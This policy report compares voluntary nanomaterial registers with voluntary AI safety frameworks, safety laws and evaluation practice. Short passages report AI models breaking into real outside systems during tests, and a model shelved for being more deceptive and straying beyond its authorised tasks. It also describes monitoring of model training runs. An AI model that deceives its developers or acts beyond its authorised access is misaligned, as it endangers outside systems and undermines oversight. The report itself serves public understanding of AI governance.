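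The closest substitute is a forecast in the EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*, prepared in 2020 to renew the rule's paperwork approval. The agency expected 165 manufacturers to send 0.52 reports each per year and 199 processors to send one each, or about 285 reports a year. It estimated that these would take about 40,000 hours, or 141 hours per report. This was close to the 154 hours it had estimated for the voluntary programme, but companies could no longer avoid the work by staying out.

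| Scheme | Who had to report | Threshold | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2009 | Makers and importers of carbon nanotubes | Named recipients | About two dozen organisations contacted |
| Canada, 2015 | Makers and importers of 206 listed materials | 100 kg in 2014 | Roughly 50 materials in use |
| France, since 2013 | Makers, importers and distributors | 100 g a year | 9,799 declarations in 2025 |
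| Belgium, since 2016 | Makers, importers, distributors and professional users | 100 g a year | 475 registrations in 2016 |
| United States, since 2017 | Makers, importers and processors | Some small companies exempt | About 285 reports a year expected from 2020 |

### What ANSES found in the French declarations

The French food, environmental and occupational health agency, ANSES, runs the R-Nano database. In *Nanomaterials* (2020), it assessed the 52,000 declarations submitted between 2013 and 2017. It found that 90% of the data on the materials' physical characteristics, such as size, surface area and surface charge, were unusable, and that only 10% of the declarations gave correct information about how the material was used. ANSES concluded that it had only partly achieved its aim of tracing nanomaterials, and that the poor data limited the register's usefulness for assessing health risks.

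The 90% of declarations that left out particle size still had some value, because each revealed that a company handled a named substance, which is more than most British or American companies revealed under the voluntary schemes. But a risk assessor who sees only "titanium dioxide" on a declaration cannot tell which toxicity studies apply to the material.

Part of the problem was that the French authorities had made the form easy to complete. To help companies adjust to the system, they accepted "information unavailable" for details of the material's identity and "not applicable" for its uses. A company could therefore meet its legal duty without supplying the facts the law was meant to collect. The voluntary British form had also let companies leave fields empty.

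Gaps in declarations then multiplied as they were copied down the supply chain. A supplier receives a number for each declaration and can give it to customers. When a customer enters the number, the website copies the supplier's description of the material into the customer's own declaration. This saves work and protects trade secrets, since the customer sees only the chemical name. But if the first supplier leaves out the particle size and 50 distributors use its number, the result is 51 incomplete declarations. In 2025, 92% of declarations used a supplier's number. Some of the original suppliers are foreign companies that use the register to help their French customers and have no duty to complete every field.

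Most of the data also went unchecked. Pavlicek and colleagues reported that the entries were not thoroughly verified and that companies were mainly responsible for their accuracy. In 2018, French officials noticed errors in the quantities that one large factory had declared, and the company corrected them after several exchanges. Officials in the countries with registers told the researchers that companies usually supplied missing information when asked. By late 2020, none of these countries had public records of penalties. Companies seem to have been willing to correct their declarations, but the authorities rarely had the time or means to find the mistakes.

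ANSES recommended ending the exemptions, verifying the data and collecting figures on how many workers might be exposed. It also recommended lowering the 50% threshold, because a material with a smaller share of nanoscale particles might still be harmful. It wanted to reconsider the French regulations that automatically keep quantities, trade names, customers and most details of a material's identity confidential. These rules protect the trade secrets that companies had feared losing under the voluntary schemes, but they also limit what independent researchers can do with the register.

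### What France has changed since

In January 2022 the authorities tightened the form. French manufacturers and importers can no longer answer "information unavailable" for certain physical characteristics, and importers cannot excuse a gap by saying their supplier gave them no information. The authorities also removed the "not applicable" option for uses and updated the list of measurement methods. The ecology ministry says nothing has changed since then and several more years of declarations are needed to judge the effect.

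The early signs of progress are mixed. ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2025) found that the information now required is enough to describe the declared substances in detail. The register still gives only a fragmentary picture of their uses, the sites that handle them and the exposure of workers and neighbours. A company can declare through its head office, so the address may not show where the substance is handled. ANSES proposed separate declarations for each site, including the number of workers concerned, and extending reporting to finished products and waste. It had not yet consulted the companies that would have to supply this information.

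ANSES's *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) gives a less favourable view of the data. The government had asked how the register would change if France adopted the revised definition of a nanomaterial that the European Commission recommended in 2022, so the agency examined 10,097 declarations from 2022, the first round to use the tightened form. Nearly 27% had no value for surface area per gram, and many of the values that companies did give were implausible. That share is not directly comparable with the 90% of 2020, which covered several characteristics and counted poor as well as missing data. Still, the stricter form did not by itself produce reliable measurements.

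The same exercise showed that the definition was still unsettled. The new definition covers only "solid" particles and excludes "single molecules", terms that companies could interpret differently. ANSES expected about 90% of the declarations to stay in the register and found only three that would almost certainly drop out. Companies had supplied too little information to judge another 926, although most of these concerned pigments that would probably stay.

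### Few new hazard tests

The registers greatly increased the number of companies that reported, and the French data have slowly become more complete. But the registers did much less to produce new knowledge about toxicity. French law allows the government to ask declarants for data on toxicity, harm to wildlife and exposure, a power that Defra lacked. Thirteen years after the French register opened, the ecology ministry reported that it had never requested any. In 2025 ANSES suggested that the government start requesting these data.

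The American rule requires companies to report what they know or can reasonably find out, which is almost exactly what the EPA asked of volunteers in 2008. It does not require new tests. The EPA also planned a separate rule to make companies test certain materials, including multi-walled carbon nanotubes, but never issued it.

New tests came from laws that let a regulator refuse or restrict a product, such as the US review of new chemicals, which covers carbon nanotubes. By 2020 the EPA had identified more than 200 notices for new nanoscale chemicals submitted since 2005. It has responded to such notices by limiting uses and releases, requiring protective equipment and, in some cases, ordering tests. A company has a reason to supply data when its sales depend on the review, but if it only has to file an annual declaration, it can keep selling a material that it reports as untested.

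Specific requirements for nanoscale forms also took effect under REACH in 2020. Companies must describe these forms and cover them in their safety assessments, but only for substances they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year. REACH can therefore require safety data for large quantities, and the French register complements it by recording small ones, including materials still in research.

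The French register has helped direct further work. Public health bodies have requested its data at least 28 times since 2013, for example to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. When ANSES noticed declarations for nanomaterials in pesticides, it wrote to the main suppliers and learned that almost all concerned added ingredients rather than the active substance. It then commissioned an exploratory study. A register without hazard data can be useful in this way if someone follows up on the declarations.

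### Carbon nanotubes after 2010

The 2008 experiments did not settle whether inhaled nanotubes could cause cancer. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified one long, rigid type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It judged the evidence on other carbon nanotubes too weak to classify them.

Japanese researchers then supplied the missing inhalation study, published in 2016. They exposed rats for two years to air containing 0.02, 0.2 or 2 milligrams of MWCNT-7 per cubic metre. Lung cancers increased in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest. The rats did not develop mesothelioma, the cancer people feared most after the injection experiments. In 2013 the American workplace safety institute NIOSH had recommended a limit of 0.001 milligrams per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes, one two-hundredth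 of the lowest concentration that increased lung cancers in the rats.

European regulators now go further than IARC did. As ANSES notes, they classify long multi-walled carbon nanotubes, though not all carbon nanotubes, as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled (category 1B, which relies largely on animal evidence). The classification supports the 2008 suspicion that length and stiffness matter, and means that a register has to record a nanotube's dimensions to be useful. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee also backed classifying silver, including its nanoscale form, as a suspected hazard to reproduction (category 2).

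### Titanium dioxide in food and in the air

Food makers used titanium dioxide for decades as a white colouring, E171, in sweets, sauces and chewing gum. It is a borderline nanomaterial because usually fewer than half its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. France suspended its use in food from January 2020. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. The EU banned E171 in food, with a transition period that ended in August 2022.

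EFSA found that the available studies could not rule out DNA damage from E171 and therefore could not support a safe daily intake. It had not shown that eating E171 causes cancer. Other authorities weighed the same uncertainty differently. Health Canada found no conclusive evidence of a danger in 2022, and in 2023 an expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency saw no need to set an intake limit. Twenty years after the Royal Society's report, major regulators still disagreed about one of the most studied nanomaterials.

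In 2020 the EU also classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, based mainly on rat studies in which large amounts of dust had overloaded the lungs. Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed appeals by France and the Commission on 1 August 2025. The ruling did not affect the separate ban on E171 in food.

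The case depended on how nanoscale particles clump together, an issue in the nanomaterial debate from the start. To judge whether the rats' lungs had been overloaded, the EU's scientific committee estimated the volume of the dust from the density of individual titanium dioxide particles. But clumps contain empty space, so the same mass takes up more room in the lung. The courts held that the committee had failed to take this into account. They did not declare the powder safe, but immature science had made the decision vulnerable to legal challenge.

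The EU has also acted where companies failed to provide enough evidence of safety. In 2024 it banned several nanomaterials from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper, after its scientific advisers found grounds for concern and gaps in the data. Under the voluntary schemes, companies had faced no consequences for missing data.

### Did the weak voluntary schemes do harm?

There is some evidence that little harm followed. No country has reported a wave of disease from engineered nanomaterials. Most of the tonnage in the French register is familiar powders, and many nanotubes end up fixed in plastics. The EPA also reviewed American nanotubes as new chemicals, so the failure of the voluntary programme did not leave them wholly unregulated. The most serious human cases on record are disputed. In 2009 Chinese doctors reported that seven women who had worked with a paint containing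 nanoparticles had lung damage, and that two of them had died. But the women had worked in a badly ventilated room with other fumes, and critics doubted that the particles were to blame.

The absence of a known epidemic is weak evidence, though, because nobody has kept track of who was exposed. France has the most extensive compulsory register. Santé publique France's *Dispositif national EpiNano* (2025) states that companies declare 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes of manufactured nanomaterials each year, but that the number of French workers potentially exposed remains unknown. *Report on the EpiNano National Program* (Chami, Delabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the health agency has discontinued EpiNano, its programme to monitor these workers, in its current form, largely because the study proved impractical and the data too complicated to collect.

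A nanomaterial could cause many cancers without anyone noticing if there were no list of the workers exposed to it. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 workers inhale a harmful nanomaterial, raising their lifetime risk of lung cancer from 6% to 7%. The material would then cause 100 cancers on top of the 600 expected anyway. Researchers with a list of the workers would probably detect the increase, since chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 50. But the extra cases would be spread over perhaps 30 years, or about three a year, so without a list no doctor would notice them in a country like France, which has around 50,000 new lung cancers annually. Cancers caused by inhaled fibres can also take decades to appear, so someone first exposed in 2006 might not fall ill until the 2030s or later.

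The evidence therefore rules out a large, rapid health disaster, but not a moderate number of slow-developing cancers among workers. The possibility of these cancers is more concerning than the lack of known victims is reassuring. Even if harm occurred, the voluntary schemes did not necessarily cause it. Compulsory reporting on the French model would have recorded more materials from 2006 onward, but it probably would not have identified the exposed workers or tested the nanotubes, because the French register has done neither.

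The clearest harm was delay, and the voluntary schemes caused only part of it. The American programme ended about four and a half years after the first public meeting in 2005. The EPA then took more than seven years to bring a reporting rule into force, although it already had evidence that most nanomaterials had gone unreported. In Britain, the scheme gave ministers a reason to wait for two years, but they did not legislate after it failed either.

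### Did they prepare the way for law?

Supporters of the voluntary approach had argued that regulators would learn from it what to ask. The best evidence for this comes from the United States. Low participation in the voluntary scheme gave the EPA a documented reason to use its legal powers, and the agency's compulsory form covers much the same subjects as the voluntary one, including workplace exposure, protective equipment and the material's properties.

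The form also suggests the learning was limited. It includes questions about surface charge, clumping and crystal structure, which matter for nanomaterials, but also about the octanol-water partition coefficient, which has no clear meaning for an insoluble particle. Like the voluntary programme, it requires only existing data.

Elsewhere, the link between voluntary schemes and compulsory reporting is weaker. British officials drew sensible lessons about asking for less information, in stages, but no British register applied them. California relied on a law passed before the American programme opened. France's register came out of the Grenelle, a national consultation on environmental policy, and the government wrote the duty to report into law without first running a voluntary scheme like Defra's. Belgium then modelled its register largely on France's. Of these compulsory schemes, only the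 American rule clearly grew out of a voluntary programme, and it took effect more than four years after France began collecting declarations.

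## How have voluntary AI safety frameworks fared so far?

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a joint set of safety promises to the White House. At the time, no American law dealt specifically with the safety of advanced AI models. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

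### What companies promised the White House

There were eight commitments. The companies would:

- have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because a thief who has them can run the model without its maker's safeguards;
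- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound;
- publish their models' abilities, limits and safety test results;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first seven companies' promise covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a new model slightly weaker than the best available was exempt. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force, but no one was responsible for monitoring whether they kept them.

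In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point wherever a company's own publications showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

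Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or about 8 of a possible 48 points. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero. These scores probably exaggerate the neglect, because companies got no credit for security measures they didn't disclose, and disclosing them in detail may help thieves. Some of the companies also hardly developed models of their own.

The overall average has similar limits. It may understate what the companies did, because they had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. It may also overstate what they did, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts.

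### Who has published a safety framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who worked with METR on the idea recalls that one aim was to make developers build safeguards faster. If a company had declared it unsafe to train a model with a given ability until specific safeguards were ready, its staff would have a strong reason to finish them in time.

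At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise their own safety frameworks. The online post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces the terms. Each company would set thresholds at which it considered severe risks intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model if, "in the extreme", no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Four more companies have since signed, for a total of 20.

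METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that December, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. So 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had done what they promised ten months after the deadline.

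Two of the six, Mistral (Europe's leading AI company) and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still published nothing by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The figure for late 2026 is therefore probably still close to 12 of 20, although one of the other four may have published since. The 60% excludes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba because they never signed.

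The twelve frameworks also differ in content. By METR's count, nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, although the Seoul promise centred on thresholds of some kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found further differences in how often developers test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold.

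### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 came out in April 2025, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety, still cited it in November 2026. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For biological weapons, it works as follows:

1. **Threshold.** A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole laboratory process without a human when connected to the right equipment.
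2. **Test.** Staff run evaluations designed to draw out the model's full ability and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. **Safeguard.** A High model needs strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against misuse and other severe harm while it is still in development. A Safeguards Report describes the measures and how well they work.
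4. **Decision.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. **Disclosure.** In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model it releases.

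People inside OpenAI make the decision at every step, and the leadership can act without the advisory group. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about incidents or dangerous capabilities. A model that the company never releases might therefore reach a threshold without the public knowing, unless a law requires disclosure.

### Two delays at OpenAI

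One of these thresholds led to expensive precautions in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it required stricter isolation and monitoring for the model. It had already stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

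OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI slowed valuable work during development, when outsiders would hardly have noticed if it had carried on, which is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. But OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had missed some training runs in which models used tools, and it strengthened its defences only after the Hugging Face incident.

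Other developers besides OpenAI have had trouble before release. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN (August 2026) reported a similar case at Meta, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported one at Google. A framework that reserves most of its safeguards for release would do little to prevent such accidents.

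OpenAI's second delay came in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), cited the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

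Shelving a flagship model for this reason is about the strongest evidence a company can give that it takes its own tests seriously. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the Preparedness Framework, because alignment was not one of the three dangers it tracked. OpenAI applied an internal standard, which it could have lowered without breaking a published promise. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers would not want a model that went beyond its instructions. The delay was short, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

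### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed serious risks for decades. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

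The scores are low partly because the standard was demanding and the field is young. To see what was already feasible, the researchers considered a hypothetical company that matched the best framework on every criterion. It would have scored 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the hypothetical company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not provide for internal audits of AI risk. None included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

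All twelve frameworks did badly at defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating what would count, so an outsider could not tell when a company had exceeded its limits. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it similarly hard to tell whether a company had kept its promises to act.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises, but a company with a vague document may still be careful in practice. The Future of Life Institute's index tries to cover practice as well. The institute gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 headings, from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies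 the institute had also graded the previous winter, four received lower grades this time, three received the same grade and only Meta improved.

The institute is an advocacy group as well as an evaluator. One of the headings in its index is whether a company's people had signed an October 2025 statement, described there as the institute's own, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A sceptic could reasonably ignore that heading, but it is only one of 37, and Stelling and colleagues, using a different method, also put Anthropic first and OpenAI well above most others in governance.

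| Study | What it scored | Companies | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | 53% (mean) | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Strength of the written framework | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | 18% (median) | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices and policies | 9 | Anthropic, 2.66 of 4.3 | 0.88 (median) | Mistral, 0.33 of 4.3 |

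The first study's scores are much higher because they were based on whether a company had done something at all. Even a small programme that rewards people for reporting flaws could earn a point. Scores in the other two studies also depended on whether the measures were good enough.

None of the three studies fully establishes whether companies follow their frameworks. The closest evidence comes from the companies. By mid-2026, two years after the Seoul summit, Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented, while the index listed those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

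### How companies have loosened and tightened their frameworks

The biggest change was to Anthropic's public commitment, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it planned to do from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved most of the demanding safety standards into the second group. Anthropic writes of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

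Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises to follow the stricter standards in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

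The argument has some merit, but it weakens the framework when it is most needed. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is costly, and stopping costs a company most when its competitors carry on. Each company must also judge what the others are doing, which is hard when much of their work is secret.

Other developers made similar changes. The news article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

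Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks line by line and found smaller changes that also made promises harder to check.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates", with no number |
| Google DeepMind | The company will update its safety argument after release | It may do so if it thinks this necessary |
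| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outsiders will test the safeguards | The company may show outsiders fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |

Companies also tightened their frameworks. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind added the risks that a model manipulates people or pursues goals its developers did not intend (misalignment). In its second version, Meta covers loss of control and promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, followed by test results. In August 2026, OpenAI made it compulsory to monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or tests.

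Anthropic's rewrite added requirements to publish a roadmap of safety goals, against which the company will grade its own progress, and Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models. The company also aims to have outside experts review the reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance, describes these documents as valuable but still largely dependent on what Anthropic reports about itself. It warns that competitors might treat the rewrite as "an excuse to weaken their commitments". On balance, it favours honesty about a company's limits over promises the company would not keep.

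Revising a framework is reasonable when the science is changing, but outsiders need an explanation to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic published its reasons at length. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification for the changes in the table.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

In November 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, underwent an outside check. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would have to achieve an 81-fold increase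 in a year. The threshold also applies if the company expects such a doubling but has not yet observed it.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI. The estimate was close to the threshold but covered only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold applies to models' abilities overall.

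METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. The timing suggests METR's work may have influenced the decision, but does not prove it.

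Readers of METR's assessment could not examine the evidence properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a competitor. But the redactions meant the public had to rely for the central finding on the word of METR, which itself relied on Anthropic for access.

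The episode still shows the value of outside review. METR found a fault in the company's report within about three months, and the company let it publish the criticism. None of the studies based on public documents could have found that fault.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to work on far stronger security, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and publish a Risk Report that at least one independent expert has reviewed. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer at this point should make a strong argument that even its own staff, or hackers working for a leading state, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

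### What the law now requires

California turned part of this voluntary system into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and cases, reproduces the legislature's reasoning that major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law therefore requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

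SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. A company must describe how it sets thresholds, for example, but the state does not set them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate".

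Some companies now keep their voluntary safety frameworks separate from the documents that show how they comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains its own approach and sometimes goes beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. If regulators enforce only the legal document, a company could still abandon its more ambitious promises without penalty.

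The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its framework requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build a very capable model below the computing threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report a critical incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

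The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers may sign the voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, order a model's withdrawal, or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

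The code also addresses the vagueness Stelling and colleagues criticised. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level their model has not yet reached, and give the EU's AI Office their framework. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework the public has not seen. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign, though it must still comply with the Act. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had taken no public position.

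| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

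The United States has no federal equivalent, but the government has used export controls to restrict AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which added safeguards to a model the company had considered too good at hacking to release widely. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Officials can therefore stop a release that a company's own framework allows, but export-control law was not written to decide which AI models are safe.

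Three larger proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of companies:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
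- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

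A separate AI Kill Switch Act, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, has been before the House of Representatives since July. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

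## Is AI safety science unsettled in the same way?

The new laws require developers to test their models, but mostly do not specify how to measure a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The gap is wider for some dangers than for others. The report found robust evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but had to rely more on theory, modelling and controlled experiments for risks from future abilities.

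Biological weapons are one of the harder cases. Testers can easily measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but they cannot safely run the experiment that would show whether those answers lead to an attack.

### What testers measure

A trained model is a file of numbers, so a developer can specify exactly which one it tested, whereas nanotube makers could rarely describe their powders so precisely. But the safeguards and tools around a model also affect what users can do with it. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

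The tested model may differ from both products. With each new model, developers publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. In the card for Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that several biology scores came from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. Even that version sometimes refused. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, but its observations are of an early snapshot and date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

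There is also no unit for how dangerous a model is. Toxicologists disagreed about whether to measure a dose of nanoparticles by mass, surface area or number, but all three are physical quantities. Anthropic asks experts to rate a model's "uplift", or how much it helps them beyond what they could find elsewhere. The scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, it is hard to know whether the model performed unevenly or the experts judged it differently.

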